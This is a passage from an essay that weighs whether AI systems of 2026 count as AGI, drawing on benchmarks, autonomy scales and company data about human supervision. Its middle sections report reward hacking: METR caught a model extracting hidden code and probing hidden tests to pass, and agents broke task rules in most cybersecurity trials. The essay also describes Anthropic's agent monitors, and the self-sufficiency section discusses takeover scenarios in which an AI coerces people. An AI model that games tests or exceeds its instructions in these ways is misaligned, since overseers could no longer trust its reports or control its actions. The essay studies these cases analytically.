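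Even so, ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people do has neither. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a few dozen small games sample only a little of that. Its measure of efficiency is also narrow, because it counts moves and ignores cost. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's high score removes one objection to calling it AGI, since a low score would have been good evidence that it lacked something people have, but it doesn't show that there are no other objections.

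### Objections to the evidence and to the definition

Marcus made two complaints. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply to Huang, which said the post contained "no evidence and no definitions." This is true, and it also applies to Brockman, since AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition or a test. His second complaint is that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions. According to Expansión, he thinks the model has made important advances in areas such as programming, but that nobody has shown it has the same ability in every area.

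Results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis support him on this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It dropped in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These tests don't establish whether Astra is above or below human level. But anyone who thinks AGI arrived with Astra has to explain why its predecessor, which did just as well overall, wasn't already AGI. Perhaps the ability to learn unfamiliar games made the difference, but neither Brockman nor Huang argued this.

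OpenAI's own figures don't show that Astra meets the Charter's definition either. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps. That seems low for a system that is supposed to outperform people at most economically valuable work, though we would need to know how people do on the same test before drawing a firm conclusion.

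Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities." No individual has all of those, so requiring them for AGI would exclude every human. Walsh suggested a fairer test when he offered to eat his hat if people failed to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Nearly every adult could pass that test, and anyone with access to the model can try it. If Walsh is right, a defender of Astra could still answer that a few odd failures don't matter when the definition says "almost all" tasks, but that answer becomes less convincing as the list of failures grows.

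Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions themselves. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without one, we couldn't say that Astra *isn't* AGI either, so her argument is a reason to drop the question or make it more precise.

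Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, accepts the concept of AGI but thinks current systems fall short of it. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In April he had said that models don't learn continuously from experience, lose track of things over long tasks, and still make basic logical mistakes. These objections are about evidence, and they don't set an unfair standard. Almost everyone can remember on Thursday what they learned on Monday, so a test that required this would exclude very few people. Astra can keep track of a single game, but that doesn't meet this requirement.

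Some definitions of AGI sound modest but are very strict. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick reviews a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, and defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model wrote six working games for a tiny keyboard after a single request, with no public instructions to follow, but Mollick calls it only "almost" AGI because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Probably no single person meets his standard either, as with Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid. A system could fail Mollick's test and still have a wider range of abilities than anyone alive, which is close to what Chen and colleagues were arguing.

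### Who is moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by demanding something harder each time a system meets the old demand. Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. Forrester accuses him of then shifting the debate to ten requirements from a bet, and says several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. If so, most people would fail those requirements, so they are no use for deciding whether a machine matches people.

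ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and says it will keep doing so. This is easier to defend, because a test is a stand-in for an ability that we can't measure directly, and if a system passes without having the wider ability, the test was a poor stand-in. ARC Prize has kept the same definition of AGI since it launched ARC-AGI-3, and says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It did change one thing in the AI companies' favor. It said in its paper that the official leaderboard would report scores without a harness of the kind OpenAI wanted, but since September it has reported scores both with and without one.

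The people announcing AGI have also changed their definitions, usually to easier ones. OpenAI began with the demanding definition in its Charter, but by September its president was describing AGI as a spiritual concept. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are "minimum viable AGI" because they can reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most tasks. Its author says he would have given those criteria in 2018, but he grants that people often use the term to include continual learning and robot bodies, which these models lack. One reply says the models are far less competent outside coding. Another insists that AGI can't have any exceptions, since otherwise it would just be a very useful narrow system, but by that rule people aren't generally intelligent either.

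We can avoid much of this by using only criteria written before the system came out. The scale by Hendrycks and colleagues and ARC Prize's definition both meet this condition. No one has yet shown that Astra qualifies as AGI under either.

El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared on November 22 that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 19th-century problem about prime numbers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that we still don't have cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and that robots can't match an eight-year-old. If the proof holds up, it would be an extraordinary achievement and might well count as the kind of discovery that Chen and colleagues put at their superhuman level. But it is a result in one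 field, with a human mathematician involved, and superintelligence requires much more breadth. LeCun's point about robots doesn't refute Musk, because most definitions of superintelligence don't require a body. His remark that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice is more relevant, because it is about how quickly a mind can learn.

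## How much human help do current systems need?

Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games without human help, but each game is small and has a definite ending. The Bun port was a real job, and Claude needed Sumner's help throughout. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires a system to be highly autonomous, so under that definition it matters whether most jobs need as much human help as the Bun port did. By late 2026 there was fairly good evidence about programming and AI research, and much less about other work. Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can see how their own staff use AI but have an interest in what the figures show.

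### How long a task can a model finish alone?

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

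These two horizons can be far apart. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. If it has even odds on a 16-hour task, its odds are 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 4 hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But someone who wants to leave a model alone with important work would care more about its 99% horizon than its 50% horizon.

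GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who learned to recognize the tasks it always got right could stop supervising those.

A horizon of 8 hours describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do a professional's daily work, because METR compares it with someone who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might need far less time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In follow-up work, METR found that models performed substantially worse when it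 judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

By May 2026, METR's tasks were no longer long enough to measure the best models well. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considers values above 16 hours unreliable. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, METR can't tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

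Cheating made the problem worse when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

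| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. The cheating is evidence that models need supervision, because a programmer who asked Sol for working code and got code that merely passed the tests would have to notice the problem.

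### Rescue in the middle of a task

Researchers' everyday requests to AI systems often lack the clear instructions and automatic scorer of a METR task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, examines such requests from the company's research staff. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of its outcome. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

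OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are probably the hardest to check, so agents may need help more often than the figure suggests. But a task that needed a one-line hint counts the same as one that needed hours of repair. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The need for human direction fits the evidence.

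In November, OpenAI updated the figures in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The results varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models.

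Some of this improvement may have come from the researchers. OpenAI warned that the researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). If they had learned what agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. But the September report found that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks over time, which would have lowered the rate. We can't tell from these figures which effect was larger.

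Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this kind of data with METR's chart. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

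OpenAI's November figures help explain how the 80% horizon can be so short. Success fell only from 46% to 35% as tasks became about twice as long. If we treat the two groups as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks and draw the kind of curve described above, success is 50% at a little over 2 hours but reaches 80% only at roughly 15 minutes. This is a rough calculation from two points, but if it is about right, agents fail at one in five tasks of that length, and length can't be the main reason for those failures.

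Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap comes from a difference in units, since he notes that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. Allowing for that would still leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI. The horizons he compares with the company data are also predicted from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly by METR. Even so, he makes a good case that a benchmark horizon of several hours is a poor guide to how long someone can leave an agent alone.

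Agents that need rescuing can still be useful. In an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. Agents also seem to have replaced some of the help that people used to give one another. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements.

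### Who directs the work?

An agent may finish a task alone and still depend on someone to choose the task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to measure this. O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks, and Epoch AI, a research organization, made a similar list of over sixty tasks for AI research. They range from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Epoch rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5:

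- At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
- At level 4, "leads", AI does most of the task from a general request. A person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- At level 5, "autonomous", AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in September 2026, using Slack messages and other internal documents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

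A person still has to approve the results at level 4, so a headline that says Claude "leads" a quarter of Anthropic's research could easily mislead readers. People closely directed Claude in most of the remaining work. But the change in six months is large, even if the exact percentage isn't reliable. Epoch calls its ratings "quite subjective", and a company that rates itself from its staff's messages may miss work that nobody wrote about.

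The scale is also a poor measure of how much time a supervisor spends. A task could stay at level 4 while its supervision shrank from an hour a day to a minute, which would matter a lot to the company paying the supervisor. Epoch raises the further problem that AI systems might not need some of the tasks on the list. For example, people write memos to share findings with colleagues, but AI systems may have other ways to do that.

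In its September report, OpenAI used Epoch's task list to sort the text its agents produced. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that text. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to release a system.

### Judging which ideas are any good

People might still make these decisions because they are better at them than AI, or only because they haven't handed them over. METR tried to find out which in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. Models continued to improve exponentially at some kinds of work, but were weaker at tasks that require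 judgment than at coding.

In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. It would help to know how many human researchers' designs they would have found useful, since most people's ideas for experiments aren't very good either. But METR's researchers design such tests for a living, so they are well placed to recognize a useful one. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

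Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in July 2026. They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results. An agent that can run every experiment but can't tell whether the results answer the question still needs a researcher to check its work.

In OpenAI's November report, some researchers described the same weakness, complaining that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said people came up with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested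 a change.

This is a small shift, and the evidence for it is researchers' memories of who thought of what. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. But AI systems may eventually develop that judgment, and one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

### Paid work outside AI research

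OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations, and hundreds of experts helped make it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. The essay attributes this gap to the need for benchmarks to be quick to run and easy to score, which tends to make their tasks tidier than real ones.

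Its author then asked AI agents to do three pieces of work that people at Epoch had already done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with over forty parameters, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article and revised it in response to about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and the author decided it would be easier to start again.

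The most tedious task, copying a finished article to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service, went no better. It takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent, transferred the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. The author was watching and could have stopped it, but using an agent saves little time if a person has to watch every click.

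These trials were one person's impressions of three tasks. They took place by February 2026, and newer models would probably do better at all of them. But METR's measurements support the point about screens, because its time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline values. A horizon that is 100 times shorter would be three minutes instead of five hours.

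AI systems score much lower on a newer test of professional work than on GDPval. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose eleven fields where they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance and law. The best model completed only 12% of the tasks. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that this model was Claude Opus 5.5, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

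The two tests differ in both their tasks and their scoring. On GDPval, a model produces a document in one go, while a finance task in GDPx may require the agent to find what it needs among thousands of files, with an eight-hour limit. The GDPval score compares a model with an expert, whereas 12% on GDPx is the share of tasks completed. A person who attempted all eleven fields in GDPx might also score very low.

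The 12% may understate what the models can do. Safety filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI do what people intend), and Astra comes first if those three fields are left out. The tasks also came from 14 startups that sell training data to AI companies. They have some reason to show that models still have a lot to learn, though that doesn't make their tasks unfair.

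In the alignment part of GDPx, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. Agents also acted beyond their instructions in several other cases in 2026. These cases show that an agent can act without supervision and still need supervision to do the job as instructed.

### Why do people still have to step in?

One proposed cause is that models learn little on the job. An editor who sends a new writer forty comments expects to send fewer next time, because the writer will have learned the publication's style. But a model that starts the next article with no record of the comments will need them all again. METR's comparison with a freelancer illustrates the same problem, since a model may match someone on their first day, but an employee will know the project much better after six months.

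Weak long-term memory is a related but slightly different cause. Memory would let a model recall that Epoch's footnotes need a special format, whereas learning would make it better at writing articles in general. A harness can supply some of the memory by saving notes. The rules Sumner added during the Bun port helped similarly, since no copy of Claude then had to remember the earlier mistakes.

Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that kept its earlier reasoning, which is direct evidence that memory matters. But the benchmark's games are short, and saving notes might not help as much with a job that lasts months, because the agent would also have to know which notes to keep and when to look at them. Better memory also wouldn't have fixed everything in Epoch's trials, where Claude had trouble with data analysis and graphs as well.

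The third cause is checking, which can take so long that handing over a task saves no time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time, as in OpenAI's October figures. If the person checks the result and redoes the task whenever the agent has failed, the person's expected time is the checking time plus 54% of three hours. This saves time only if checking takes less than about 1 hour and 23 minutes. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is about 2 hours and 6 minutes.

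The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the checker catches every failure. But a hint may be enough for the agent to fix a failed attempt, which makes delegation more attractive, and the checker may miss some failures, which makes it less attractive. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look complete but contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. If checking the work takes as long as doing it, delegation saves time only when the person trusts the agent enough to skip the check.

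The time people spend reviewing code limits how much faster agents can speed up a job. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review. Even if AI reduced the writing time to zero, the review would still take two hours, so the job would be at most five times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit and that human code review is now holding up the work.

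Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automation could increase the need for checking while making people less able to do it. Agents produce more code and experiments, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But Chan and colleagues also list effects in the other direction. For example, agents leave detailed logs, and could free up people's time for review or help with the checking.

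Anthropic already relies heavily on machines to monitor its AI agents. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before it happened. Mint reports that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These systems look for dangerous or unauthorized behavior, so they wouldn't necessarily flag a badly designed experiment.

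How hard work is to check also affects what models learn. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognize success. It has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, as Newsroom America notes, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may be ill-defined or take a long time to confirm. Models may therefore be slowest to master the work that people find hardest to check.

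The Bun port was unusually well suited to AI because, unlike most jobs, it started with a working program and a complete test suite. One engineer could supervise so much work largely because he could check the new code against both. Each copy of Claude could also see from the old code what its part had to do, so weak memory did less harm than it would have done in a project that began with a vague idea.

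Companies could make other jobs more like this one by writing thorough tests before agents start. Where good tests are possible, people should then have to rescue agents and check their work less often. But someone would have to decide what the tests should measure, and when METR's researchers gave models a task of that kind, they found none of the designs useful.

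## Does needing human help disqualify a system as AGI?

By late 2026, AI agents could do a lot of skilled work, but people often had to get them unstuck partway through and check the results. Some researchers think needing this help doesn't affect whether the systems are AGI, because autonomy and intelligence are different things. Others think a system that keeps getting stuck lacks part of what "general intelligence" means. A much stricter test is whether AI could keep civilization going if every human vanished.

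### Autonomy on a scale of its own

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance and breadth. The six levels of their autonomy scale describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column of the table gives the kind of AI they think would probably make each arrangement practical.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI it probably requires |
|---|---|---|---|
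| 0, No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1, Tool | the person controls the task and automates minor parts | a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2, Consultant | the AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | both work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
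| 4, Expert | the AI leads, and the person gives feedback or does parts of the task | scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5, Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that works alone (none in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

More capable systems can operate at higher levels of autonomy, but people don't have to use them that way. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, someone taking a driving test will have to do the driving, and that won't make the car's software less capable. Morris and colleagues conclude that a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

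The Bun port was close to level 4, since Claude did most of the work while Sumner gave guidance and repaired the process. According to the table, level 4 probably requires Expert AGI. But Morris and colleagues expect general systems to be better at some tasks than others, so a system could work with high autonomy in programming long before it could in other fields.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as its developers' choice, defining it as the extent to which they designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their example is an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it,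 and they split the work. At level 3, the agent plans and does the research while the user comments on it and may have no way to take over. At higher levels, the user only approves the agent's actions or watches.

An agent can also have a lot of autonomy and very little ability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but does large numbers of sums in the background without supervision. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes numerical requirements for each stage on the way to AGI, and they follow the same pattern. Fixed automation, the lowest stage, needs an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while an agent built on a language model needs only 0.5 on bounded tasks, because scripted workflows are so much easier.

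*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines its own six levels of autonomy and warns that they don't measure intelligence or scientific merit. A system that chose and ran thousands of dull experiments within a fixed question would reach level 3, while one that made a brilliant discovery in a single dataset and then stopped would be at level 1.

People depend on others too. A surgeon can't operate without an anesthetist, and most employees have a manager who decides what they work on. We wouldn't say a biologist had become less intelligent because her university started to require approval for each experiment. People also rely on tools, and Morris and colleagues point out that it wouldn't be very informative to compare a self-driving car with a person whose car has no modern safety aids. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar intuition in *Does AI already have human-level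 intelligence?* when they describe an oracle that speaks only when questioned.

These cases show that someone can need help and still be intelligent, depending on the kind of help. The anesthetist does a different job from the surgeon, and the biologist could run her experiments without the approval. But if the surgeon needed someone to remind him every ten minutes which operation he was performing, we would start to question his intelligence.

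### Permission or ability?

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". The best argument for this condition is that a system lacks an ability if it can't continue without human help. A system that waits for approval, however, may be able to continue on its own but not be permitted to. Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it describes what developers designed the agent to do.

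We could test whether a system needs human help by taking the help away. Suppose two agents each complete 90 out of 100 tasks when a person is available to answer questions. Without that person, the first completes 85 and the second completes 20. Only the first can manage alone, even if both asked for approval equally often when the person was available.

According to *Defining AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues want evaluations of autonomy to measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. Counting requests wouldn't be enough, because an agent that guesses instead of asking when it should would request very little, and its user might discover the mistakes only at the end. Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask as an ability, so by their standards this agent would be less capable, even though it appears independent.

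In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) disagreed with the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. This was partly because the model couldn't do some useful mental work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. She said agents had already surpassed experts at tasks they could do in one go, but were less successful at long, open-ended projects. She attributed their difficulty with long projects to weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and doubted that a perfect prompt or harness would be enough to fix it.

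If she is right, the disagreement about autonomy is smaller than it looks. Learning and memory are mental abilities, and the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues already tests for memory without mentioning autonomy. Someone who leaves autonomy out of the definition, but expects a system to learn and remember as well as a person, will still deny that most systems needing constant human help are AGI. The two sides would disagree mainly about systems that have all the mental abilities of a person but can't work alone, and there may not be many of those.

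Some of the remaining disagreement is about which stage of development to call AGI. Morris and colleagues think many definitions best fit their Competent AGI level, but they match OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. They also expect full autonomy to become practical at around the Exceptional level. A system could therefore be AGI by many definitions well before it met OpenAI's. Keep the Future Human calls systems that do most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy "partial" AGI, and those that can do roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously "full" AGI. Using two terms is clearer than arguing over one, though the definition of partial AGI doesn't specify how limited the autonomy can be.

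One reasonable limit is the help that a competent person in the same job would get. Employees don't usually choose their company's goals, and accountants aren't expected to repair the power grid, so help with goals and physical upkeep wouldn't count against a system. Asking an occasional question or having its work reviewed normally wouldn't either. It would count against the system if people often had to rescue it, or if its work were so unreliable that someone had to check every line.

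By this standard, the Bun port shows a real shortfall, but not a huge one. Any client would have had to decide to move the program to Rust. A good team of contractors probably wouldn't have needed the client to stop them from discarding one another's changes, or to tell them that empty placeholders don't count as finished work. But one engineer in charge of 64 contractors would also have spent some time managing them.

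Supervision for safety is harder to classify. Several agents exceeded their instructions in 2026, so companies have good reason to require human approval for what even skilled agents do. Needing that approval doesn't imply a lack of intelligence. Banks audit their traders, and the cleverest ones may need it most. Morris and colleagues include trustworthiness in their top level of autonomy, which assumes that the AI does what people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. A system could therefore match people at every mental task and still not be fit for that level.

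### Could AI carry on without us?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a much stricter test in a post on X. According to Coinlive, he defined AGI as AI powerful enough that, if all humans suddenly disappeared and the AI had robot bodies, it could continue civilization on its own. He admitted that this would be very difficult to measure, but he thought it captured what many people feel is missing from the AI tools they know, which constantly rely on human input.

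Buterin's test assumes the AI already has robot bodies, so it measures what the AI could do with them. It is an odd test of *human-level* ability, though, because no single human could pass it. A brilliant engineer left alone on Earth couldn't run the power stations, farms and hospitals. Humanity can run them only because billions of people know different things. An AI system might make up for that by running many copies of itself, but it would be fairer to compare those copies with a society than with a person. The test would then measure whether AI can replace a civilization, and a system could fall far short of that while matching any individual at any job.

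Cotra's "self-sufficient AI" is similar, but it requires the machines to exist. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She doesn't offer this as a definition of AGI, a term she tries to avoid because she considers it vague. She wants a milestone that is less open to interpretation.

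The self-sufficiency milestone depends on deployment as well as capability, because the machines must exist. Suppose AI could build and maintain power stations by operating robots, but people still did that work. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed, although Cotra allows that they might find some creative way out.

She calls this dependence "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do all of it, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If she is right, AI would be deployed soon after it became capable, and the milestone would be a fairly good guide to both capability and deployment.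 Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future in an important way, and she thinks a good milestone should reveal such disagreements.

Timothy B. Lee disagrees. He and Cotra discuss the delivery robots he saw at George Mason University six years before their conversation. The robots worked well and seemed useful, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't. This is a fair warning that a machine can work well and still take years to become common. It is less persuasive about chip factories, because delivering lunches has thin profit margins and AI companies are desperate for chips.

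The obvious objection to using self-sufficiency as a test of AGI is that it measures robots and factories instead of intelligence. The same model could run in a world where robots already operate the mines and power stations, or in one where a law reserves those jobs for people, and it could be self-sufficient only in the first. This is why Morris and colleagues reject definitions that depend on deployment, since legal and social obstacles would then affect whether a system counts as AGI.

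Self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee intelligence either, since bacteria have copied themselves for billions of years without human help. Cotra would reply that AI systems running on anything like today's chips depend on far more complicated hardware, and that maintaining it would take a very broad range of extreme abilities. She is probably right, so self-sufficiency in such systems would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But AI that isn't self-sufficient could be just as intelligent, so self-sufficiency is a poor definition of AGI.

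It works better for her purpose of judging whether AI systems could take over the world. AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would shut itself down too. Even for that purpose, a yes-or-no answer may be too crude, because she expects a period when a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether machines could replace them. In the conversation with Lee, she suggests counting how many people the AI systems still need. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, and says the difference between a million and a thousand would matter a great deal for a takeover, since an AI might be able to coerce or recruit a small group.

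### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra has also proposed a way to measure dependence on people within a single sector, such as farming or AI research. She asks what would happen to output if we removed all the people, or all the machines. In Planned Obsolescence, she names three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the point at which machines alone can produce something, however little.
- Parity is the point at which removing the AIs does more damage than removing the people.
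- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would increase output.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Output with people and AIs working together is set to 100 in each row, though that output would probably grow a lot between one threshold and the next.

| Threshold | People and AIs together | People removed | AIs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | doesn't matter |
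| Parity | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | doesn't matter |

At parity, removing the people reduces output by 65 and removing the AIs reduces it by 70. These losses add up to 135, which is more than the total output of 100. The AIs could produce 35 alone and the people 30, and the other 35 exists only because they work together. That 35 is lost whichever group we remove, so it is counted twice. The losses would add up to exactly 100 only if neither group's work affected the other's.

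Farm machinery is an extreme example of technology that is enormously valuable but hasn't reached adequacy. Cotra thinks that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to work without machines, like medieval peasants. Without the farmers, yields would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plant anything by themselves. Similarly, people who say that AI already does most of the work in some field and people who say that it would be useless there without humans may both be right.

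Supremacy means that AI systems do better without people than with them. Even people who try to stay out of the way use up resources, because dealing with them takes time and they need food. Cotra's example is chess, where computers playing alone would win more games per dollar than teams of people and computers. A team can draw against a computer, but only if the human defers to the machine on every move. Buterin's definition of superintelligence is close to this threshold. He applies the term once people no longer add any value by taking part, and he also mentions chess.

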